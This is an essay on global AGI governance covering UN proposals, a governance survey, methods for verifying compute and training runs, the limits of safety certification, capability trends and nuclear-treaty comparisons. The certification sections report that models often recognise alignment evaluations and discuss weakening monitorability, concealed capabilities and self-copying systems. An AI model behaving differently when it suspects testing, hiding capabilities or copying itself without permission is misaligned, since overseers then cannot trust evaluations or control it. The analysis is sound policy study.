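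The observatory would follow research that could lead to AGI and would give governments early warning of dangers. It would collect published research, test results and incident reports, and draw on the scientific panel's work and UNESCO's assessments of national readiness. Its weakness is that, as Ressa noted, outsiders see only what developers choose to share. Without a legal right to more, the observatory would often learn of a breakthrough only when it was publicly announced. It would also have to work faster than the scientific panel, which took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. That is quick for 40 people who have to agree, but too slow for an early warning.

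Certification would show that a system is safe enough to use. The UNCPGA panel wants it to cover whether the system is aligned with human values, whether it behaves in a controlled and honest way, and whether its developers built it securely. In the Millennium Project's earlier design, a UN agency would certify national licensing procedures and wouldn't normally test systems itself. A Canadian developer, for example, would have to prove to a Canadian authority that its system was safe in order to get a licence. Other countries could then rely on that licence because the UN agency had certified that Canada's procedure was sound.

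This would spare the UN from employing thousands of testers, but a lenient national authority might attract developers. The agency could withdraw its certificate from that country, but this would penalise it only if other governments closed their markets to systems licensed there. More basically, nobody knows how to prove that a system is aligned or honest. The UNCPGA panel itself cites research in which one model often recognised when researchers were testing it, so good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour afterwards. A certificate could then do harm by making people trust a system they would otherwise have watched closely.

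The framework convention would be the legal basis for the rest. States would first agree on aims and procedures and leave the detailed duties to later protocols, which they could revise as the technology changed. The UNCPGA panel wants the convention to define levels of risk and a response to each, ranging from common standards and licences to joint international research centres for the most dangerous work. The convention would also set red lines that no developer may cross. It would take effect through national law.

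Drafting those red lines would be difficult. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, discusses the problem in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book that Chesterman reviews. Maas is sceptical of banning particular techniques, because most also have harmless uses. Bans aimed at particular harms have worked better in the past, but drafters have to specify exactly which harm they mean. He proposes instead to base bans on what a system can do. A treaty might then forbid systems that can copy themselves to outside computers without permission, however their developers trained them.

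Even a well-drafted convention could have little effect. Governments might agree to its aims but never agree on protocols, or the states with frontier developers might join the convention but decline the protocols that restrict them. The Council of Europe already opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but the UNCPGA panel's terms of reference place it among efforts that concentrate on narrower kinds of AI.

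The feasibility study is the least demanding proposal. It would set out what powers, members and budget a UN agency for AGI would need, and governments could ignore the result. The UNCPGA panel notes that some people have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Slides from the *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023) by The Millennium Project, Glenn's own organisation, describe a body like that agency or the World Trade Organization as the easiest kind to understand but "likely to be too static to manage AGI".

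A study of such an agency would also have to address funding. At the July briefing, Guterres complained that because some members pay late or not at all, the UN had to return unspent funds it had never received. The General Assembly has suspended the rule requiring those returns on a trial basis. An agency that depended on the same members would still struggle to match what AI companies pay the people it most needed to hire.

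### The request for a special session

The UNCPGA panel asked the Assembly to consider all four proposals at a special session on AGI, which its terms of reference describe as probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global discussion. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General must call a special session if the Security Council or a majority of UN members (97 governments) requests one.

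The Assembly has held no such session. A year after the panel reported, Glenn's slides still listed a request by member states as a point for discussion. They also listed a possible workaround: a resolution under which willing governments would study a UN agency without waiting for the others. Meanwhile, the UN has put its effort into the Dialogue, and the schedule for its next meeting and follow-up already runs until September 2027.

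The Dialogue is an imperfect substitute for a special session because it had only two days in Geneva for four themes covering all civilian AI, and AGI was not one of its main subjects. At a special session, governments could spend several days on AGI and negotiate a final text line by line. But that text would be a recommendation, like other Assembly resolutions, and the American government would probably reject it. The session would be useful mainly for showing how many governments want a convention and what they would accept in it, which nobody knows yet.

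### The survey behind the designs

The UNCPGA panel's proposals resemble ideas that the Millennium Project had already collected. In the first phase of its study, the Project compiled answers to 22 questions from 55 experts and other prominent people. It interviewed about 25 of them and took the views of the other 30 from published material. Sam Altman's answers, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The list also includes Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who may not have taken part either.

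The second phase was the Real-Time Delphi, which ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants scored 41 possible rules and design features, with 10 as the top score. The Millennium Project reports the share who gave each item a 9 or a 10. The most popular was a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, at 75%. Early forms of the later proposals also appear:

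- 59% gave a 9 or 10 to watching for signs of superintelligence and warning governments, much as the observatory would.
- 57% did so for requiring developers to prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence.
- 57% also did so for requiring compliance with a UN convention on AGI.

Participants then rated how effective five models of global governance would be. These are the numbers of people behind the ratings, with the percentages recalculated from them:

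| Model | High or very high | "50/50" | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, using narrow AI systems to monitor AGI | 90 (50%) | 54 (30%) | 35 (20%) |
| A UN AGI agency in the lead, with some tasks given to the ITU, the WTO and the UN Development Programme | 85 (46%) | 54 (29%) | 45 (24%) |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 84 (45%) | 57 (30%) | 46 (25%) |
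| The most powerful chips kept in a few centres under international supervision, with equal access for treaty members | 75 (42%) | 41 (23%) | 64 (36%) |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 (41%) | 63 (33%) | 49 (26%) |

The published figures for the first two are 51% and 47%, because the Millennium Project added percentages that it had already rounded.

Participants didn't clearly prefer any one model. The model with the most favourable ratings received only 15 more than the model with the fewest. A UN agency and AGI that nobody owns did almost equally well, although they are close to opposites. Since participants rated each model separately, some may have approved of both. The proposal to gather chips in a few centres, which the Millennium Project credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, met the most opposition. Participants objected that governments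 wouldn't hand over their own systems and that the centres would be an irresistible target for hackers. Some comments on a UN-led agency were just as blunt, including one that called all existing institutions "dangerously slow".

Accounts of the survey's size vary, giving 229 or 335 participants from 47 or 65 countries. The larger figures are for people who looked at the questionnaire, as 338 signed in, from 65 countries. Glenn writes in an overview that 335 people assessed the proposals, which is an overstatement because only 229 answered any questions. The report's list of participants has a little over 210 names, from 47 countries. Between 179 and 190 people rated each governance model, a little over half of the 335.

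The Millennium Project's nodes and other contacts recruited the participants, so they were not a random sample of any profession or country. The organisers deliberately sought lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AI experts, reasonably judging that a trusted system would need all of them. The list includes Stuart Russell and a few other people known for their work on AI. It also includes Glenn, five others who list the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation, and five people from one Basque company. Europe supplied 39% of participants and Africa 3%. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men.

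A survey like this is a good way to collect ideas and objections, and the comments are often more informative than the scores, but it can't show what share of experts favours a UN agency. The survey's questions about rules and licences covered only "nonmilitary" AGI, which left out the hardest cases. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from military research and thought no UN agency would be effective in that case.

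### One agency or many bodies

The five models in the survey are a small selection of those proposed. In 2023, Maas and José Villalobos, who later joined the UNCPGA panel, mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. According to Natorski, they sorted the possible tasks into seven groups, including building scientific agreement, enforcing rules, responding to emergencies, doing joint research and sharing the benefits.

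A single agency could carry out several of these tasks and share information among them. If its scientists found a dangerous capability, its inspectors could start looking for it the next day. Every country would know whom to call after an accident. But the tasks need different members. Scientific advice needs people independent of governments, while enforcement needs the governments that have power over developers. Sharing the benefits requires nearly every country to take part. If one agency tried to do all of this, readers might lose trust in its scientific reports whenever its inspectors upset a powerful member.

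In his book, Maas makes a case for working with a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in overall charge. These bodies can try different rules, learn from one another and reflect the priorities of different countries. Small groups of like-minded states can also settle on a norm before the rest are ready. In Geneva, Baerbock gave the example of India, which objected to a feature of the AI system Grok that let users digitally undress women and girls in photographs. The feature soon disappeared. India was a large enough market to get this result without a treaty.

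A regime complex already exists, with some duplication. The ITU held its own AI Governance Dialogue in 2025, a year before the General Assembly's. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggests that the "Ten Pillars" the ITU event's co-chairs drew up could feed into the Assembly's dialogue.

Chesterman finds this view of fragmentation too optimistic. He observes that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, although the states and companies that could act have different kinds of power and little reason to use it for a common purpose. He also notes that Maas writes more than 600 pages on the architecture of AI governance without mentioning an architect. Major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the creation of the UN followed the Second World War. New norms spread slowly through small groups, and there may not be time for that.

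This criticism is persuasive, but it applies equally to a single agency, because the governments that would have to found it are now reluctant to restrain their own developers. If the United States and China wanted limits on self-improving systems, they could write them into a convention, an agency's rules or a bilateral deal, but neither a central agency nor a network of smaller bodies will impose limits on the two countries against their wishes.

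The choice of design matters more where institutions might leave gaps. A patchwork can still reduce everyday harms such as fraud, but a single gap can be enough to allow a runaway system. Military development is already such a gap. The scientific panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons under a separate treaty, but it deals with how weapons are used, and it has made little progress. No UN body oversees a defence ministry that trains an AGI, although Guterres pointed out in Geneva that the same models and chips are already in use on battlefields. A single agency would probably leave the same gap, because governments would be even less willing to open their military laboratories to it than their companies' data centres.

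### A pause instead of new institutions

David Wood, the futurist who compared the UNCPGA to the House of Lords on his blog, also wrote one of the Millennium Project's five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035. But he thinks AGI development should pause rather than continue under governance. A pause was not among the five models in the survey.

The UN's timetable is a good argument for Wood's case for a pause. Governments will have taken three years to get from the Compact to common understandings about priorities, if they reach any, and developers will have trained several generations of models in that time. A pause would let the institutions catch up. It would also be a simpler rule than most alternatives, because inspectors would have to check only that nobody was training a larger model and wouldn't need to judge whether the model shared human values. At first, a pause would need the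 consent of only a few parties.

One reply is that a pause is a form of governance and needs much of the same institutional support. Somebody has to define which training runs must stop, notice if one continues, and decide when work can resume. The observatory could help detect violations, a treaty could make the pause binding, and certification could provide the test for ending it. Without such a test, a pause would end when governments lost patience, or it might never end. Amodei's objection, that authoritarian states might continue and reach AGI first, is strongest against a pause that only democratic countries observe.

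A pause would also delay the benefits of AGI, and the UNCPGA panel lists the loss of those benefits among the six dangers of doing nothing. But people could still use existing models, so they would miss what more advanced models would have added during the delay. Guterres took a middle position in September, when he asked the world to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", which means developing the ability to slow down before deciding whether to use it.

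How much Wood's and Glenn's positions differ also depends on how strictly regulators would apply Glenn's designs. Under the Millennium Project's licensing scheme, a developer has to prove that an AGI is safe before it gets a licence. The UNCPGA panel, which Glenn chaired, wrote that the leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with a high degree of certainty. If that is still true, a licensing authority that applied the rule strictly would have to refuse every application for an AGI, which would amount to a pause until someone could prove that one was safe.

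## Checking compliance while the technology changes

Whether governments choose licences or a pause, inspectors would have to check developers' claims about how much compute they use, what they use it for, and whether their models are safe.

Suppose a developer declares that 50,000 chips in Texas spent March answering customers' questions, and that it had no others running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates the problems in checking such a declaration. Inspectors must confirm that the chips did what the developer said, that the agreement allows this work, and that the developer left nothing out. Evidence from the site can help with the first two, but the third is harder because undeclared chips could be anywhere.

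### From the chip factory to the training run

Compute is the natural place to start checking compliance, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. If manufacturers began recording the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, inspectors would know how many new chips exist and who first bought them. They wouldn't know about chips sold earlier, and the records would go out of date as owners resold chips or rented them out. For example, a list of buyers would not have revealed the Chinese companies that rented computing power from data centres in third countries.

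A stockpile of chips doesn't have to be huge to matter. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 10,000 running at 40% of that capacity would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's rules on systemic risk apply. It would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷, which is probably closer to what the most capable models now need. The owner could reproduce an older model but couldn't keep up with the frontier unless training became much more efficient.

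Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. At a declared data centre, they can count the chips, then watch the entrances so that none arrive or leave unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible and achievable within two years, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

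*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include monitoring devices in or beside the chips. But inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, so some schemes would first move all advanced chips into monitored facilities. Keeping an advanced chip anywhere else would then be a breach, and inspectors would only have to find the chip, not determine what it was being used for.

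Electricity use could help inspectors find a data centre. Including its share of the servers and cooling, each H200 chip needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 13 megawatts and give off as much heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists power, heat and network traffic among the clues that inspectors could gather from outside a data centre.

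It is much harder to tell from power use what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. A small training run can also go unnoticed in a large site's power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, roughly a thousandth of what a 130-megawatt data centre draws. Power use is also an unreliable guide to the number of chips at a site that mixes old and new ones, because older chips are less energy-efficient.

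The remaining step is to compare a developer's account of its training runs with evidence from the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when prohibited runs are rare. If inspectors screened 10,000 computing jobs, including 100 prohibited training runs, and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 of the prohibited runs but also flag 495 permitted jobs. About five in six alarms would be false. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on operators trying to deceive it, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several providers.

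Inspectors would therefore need further checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines one option, measuring the electric current that a chip draws. The author recorded the current of an H200 chip while it trained models, served users and did unrelated work. In some recordings, the operator had declared training as serving users, so the test was more realistic than one with an honest operator. But it used only one type of chip on purpose-built equipment, and a treaty would need the method to work across whole data centres.

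Another approach is to record short codes, called fingerprints, calculated from all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could later compare them with the work the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design that doesn't require a processor both sides trust. That would be useful in a deal between the United States and China, since neither would want to rely on a monitoring chip the other had made.

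If these methods don't give inspectors enough assurance about how an owner is using its chips, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to check that they stay off. This gives developers a strong reason to make their data centres easy to inspect. Switching off chips would be extremely expensive for companies that have committed trillions of dollars to data centres, so they would fight hard over how much assurance is enough.

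The treaty would let people keep using existing models such as ChatGPT, so inspectors must be able to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One suggestion is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, because large-scale training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does.

### Better algorithms and copied models

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need an eighth as many, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in one year instead of eight.

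| Hidden H200 chips | Power needed | Time to train a 10²⁵ model today | Time to train a 10²⁷ model today | Time to train its equal in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 29 days | 7.9 years | 12 months |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months | 36 days |

Governments could respond by lowering the limit on compute every year, but this would bring more companies and universities under the limit and give inspectors more sites to watch. They could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check compliance with such restrictions. Auditors could work inside laboratories, and researchers could learn the rules and how to report breaches. Outside testers could also look for models that are more capable than a developer's declared work would explain, which might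 prompt a closer inspection.

It is hard to know what improvement to expect. The same paper acknowledges that researchers have no strong basis for predicting a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it. A surprising result could therefore be a sign of secret research, or the prediction could have been wrong.

Copying is a separate problem because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, form a file that anyone can duplicate. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Monitoring the traffic out of a data centre could make theft harder, but it can't bring back a model that someone has already stolen or that its developer has released for anyone to download. An agreement on training can limit how capable the next models are, but existing copies remain usable.

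### Why safety is harder to certify than quantity

Two inspectors who count the same chips should get the same number, but to certify a model as safe, they would have to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.

If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, and the tests are a random sample of the tasks it will later perform, an inspector can be 95% confident that it will fail less than about 0.3% of those tasks. For a model that performs a million tasks a day, that still allows almost 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a million tasks, the inspector would need about three million tests without a failure. Even that rate would allow up to about one failure a day, which is too many if a single failure could be catastrophic.

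This calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

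The figure makes the results weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports in its abstract that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

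Tests can't settle whether a model is safe, so its developer has to argue that it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the argument about misalignment in eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Several supporting claims use the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the analysis that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

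Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

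Limited capability is a reason to call a model's risk low only until developers train a more capable one. Good safeguards might protect people from the next model too, but a certificate based on limited capability would need an early expiry date.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. METR has since gained much better access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

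Better access for METR did not mean full disclosure to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

An international inspectorate would have a worse version of this problem. Its staff might include people from countries that Anthropic wants to stay ahead of, and the best evidence about a model's safety often includes details of how its developers built it. A count of chips reveals much less. So governments that agree to data centre inspections may still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine the models.

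More evidence doesn't always lead to a clear answer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also find it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

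### Six doublings between two UN meetings

Four months is a long time at the current rate of progress. METR measures that progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long the model works. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

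UN members took about 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the November rate, time horizons would double about six times in that period, growing roughly 69-fold.

This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because the rate has varied. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three earlier rates, all slower:

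| Period | Doubling time | Doublings in 22 months | Growth in 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer historical trend | 210 days | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.6 | 12-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 5.0 | 31-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 6.1 | 69-fold |

If horizons grew at the 2024 rate in the last months of 2024, at the 2025 rate throughout 2025 and at the newest rate in 2026, they would have doubled about five times between the two UN events. That is about 30-fold growth, less than half the headline figure but still far more than the institutions had changed.

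Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over so many months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, 69-fold growth would become 47-fold or 111-fold. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

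A time horizon 69 times as long does not make a model 69 times as capable. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks at work are also messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and results that can mostly be scored. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside two companies. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark trend overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful in real research, and governments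 may have somewhat more time than it implies.

The testers are struggling to keep up as well. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November it had harder tasks, and public models reached up to 27 hours on them. Measuring long tasks well is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each one. In an earlier update, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. A treaty that set limits by capability might therefore depend on tests that nobody had written when governments signed it. A limit on compute avoids this problem, but governments would have to keep revising it as algorithms improved.

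### How long checking will stay feasible

For now, inspectors would have several advantages. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and the United States and China have most of the capacity of the largest AI clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H200s uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, which is hard to hide from a utility company or a heat-detecting satellite. New clusters also depend on a supply chain in which Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a step. If those companies refused to supply anyone who barred inspectors, they could enforce much of an agreement before any government had to impose sanctions.

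An agreement could last even if inspectors missed some breaches. In the worked example of two developers with L at 100, detecting half of all breaches instead of one in ten would lower Dasdan's threshold for a lasting agreement from 84% to 52%, most of the way to the 35% threshold with perfect detection. But the threshold assumes there will be a next round, and there may not be one after AGI, so inspectors need to find a dangerous training run before it finishes.

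Some of these advantages will weaken. Once China's own chip industry catches up, a register of chips will need cooperation from the Chinese government as well as from companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Better algorithms and better chips will also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

The line between training and inference may also become less useful. If an agreement banned new training but let companies run existing models, they could still use AI agents to look for more efficient training methods, and inspectors would not recognise this use of the chips as a violation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

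Delay could quickly use up the advantages. As a rough timetable, suppose governments take 22 months to approve inspections, the time they took to get from the Compact to the first Dialogue, and inspectors then need the full two years to set up monitoring at data centres. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H200s could by then take about seven months, instead of almost eight years at the start, to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁷ operations today.

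Governments could shorten this timetable by starting with the records. The countries that host the main chipmakers could now require them to register every advanced chip they sell, before anyone has agreed on limits on the chips' use. Until they do, each year's production adds to the unregistered chips that inspectors would later have to find.

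## How earlier global agreements compare

Nuclear inspectors have tracked uranium and plutonium for decades, and a register of advanced chips would copy that practice. Glenn and the UNCPGA panel both compare AGI with nuclear technology, so nuclear control is a natural first test of whether AGI is harder to manage than anything before it. Four other cases cover different kinds of problem: biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer, climate change, and smallpox. In all five, sovereign states had to act together with no authority able to command them.

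### Nuclear weapons: few new owners, slow disarmament

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise to accept inspections and never to acquire such weapons, in return for a share in civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

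The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares what it holds. At each plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790 should have 510. If inspectors find only 500, someone has to explain the missing 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

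Nuclear material accounting is less reliable at large plants. If 8,000 kilograms of plutonium pass through a plant in a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras. Accounting also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. According to the IAEA, 191 states have safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also have the protocol.

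Inspectors see little of the most dangerous nuclear material, though. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists about 1,805 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium worldwide. Only about 170 tonnes are under safeguards or other monitoring, because the NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their military stocks to inspection.

The best result of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the small number of nuclear-armed states. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them. The NPT isn't the only reason, since American allies such as Japan and West Germany also had Washington's promise of protection, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too gloomy. States that wanted a bomb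 also had good reason not to join. Still, of the many states that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has acquired them.

Nuclear disarmament has been slower. Jonathan Granoff, quoted in Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), calls the fall from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 13,000 proof that progress is possible. Most of the reduction came from American and Russian decisions after the Cold War and from treaties between the two countries. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI estimates that 12,187 warheads remained in January and expects the total to start rising again.

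The bargain between the two groups of states is also under strain. In May 2026, the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. By his fourth and final draft, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had removed a call for a successor to New START and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but the parties still could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the same pattern in 2015 and 2022, when a single regional dispute blocked agreement each time. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

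Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force. The more immediate damage is in Iran, where Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in June 2025 in the name of stopping proliferation. SIPRI notes that the attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there. A government that bombed a rival's data centres, one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, would probably lose any information it had been getting from inspectors about what was inside.

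### How long fear took to produce agreements

Glenn argues in his essay for the Club of Rome that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. The history only partly supports this argument, because the agreements came late.

The United States used nuclear weapons in August 1945 and within a year proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed because the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviets tested their own weapon in 1949. This early period, which produced no limits on nuclear weapons, most resembles the situation with AGI today, since people could already see the danger and only a few parties had the technology.

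Limits on nuclear weapons came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. Crew members later said that its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the crisis, and two months later they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

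Later treaties also followed frightening events. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. That year, scientists also warned of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. David Wood, in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), thinks this warning helped change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders, who agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But the world's nuclear arsenals had kept growing until the mid-1980s, through four decades of fear and attempts at arms control.

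Fear of a rival can even lead states to leave an agreement. SIPRI records that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they saw Russia as a threat. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. In 1963, fear of a disaster that neither side could control seems to have helped, along with evidence that it had nearly happened. Glenn's analogy would therefore be stronger if American and Chinese leaders feared AGI itself more than they feared each other getting it first.

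The NPT also required little of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two rivals that did most to write it. They kept their nuclear weapons and worked together to stop other countries from getting any. If the United States and China followed that example, they would keep the most advanced chips and models from everyone else and continue racing each other. Fewer parties would be able to cause a catastrophe, but the agreement would not restrain the two most capable.

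Glenn's own timetable is the biggest problem for his analogy. He puts self-improving AGI two to five years away, while governments took 18 years from 1945 to ban most nuclear tests. After the Cuban crisis, however, they needed only ten months. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. That channel is comparable to the hotline, which was also modest and quickly agreed. A limit on what either country may build would be comparable to the later treaties, but a crisis serious enough to produce such a limit might itself be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

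### The panel's comparison with nuclear energy

The UNCPGA panel calls AGI governance "far more complex than nuclear energy" in one clause of its proposal to study a UN agency, quoted by dw2. The Millennium Project's slides, *AGI governance* (2025), change this to "far more complex than managing nuclear systems as with IAEA". The change matters because power station regulators try to prevent accidents, while the IAEA's inspectors mainly look for cheating.

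AGI would be technically harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors use the same threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium in every country, but an AGI inspectorate would have no agreed threshold for danger. It could count chips, but the number needed for a given capability would keep falling. It would also have to track software that can be copied from one computer to another. Physicists understood how a nuclear bomb works before anyone negotiated controls on it, an advantage that AGI negotiators may not have.

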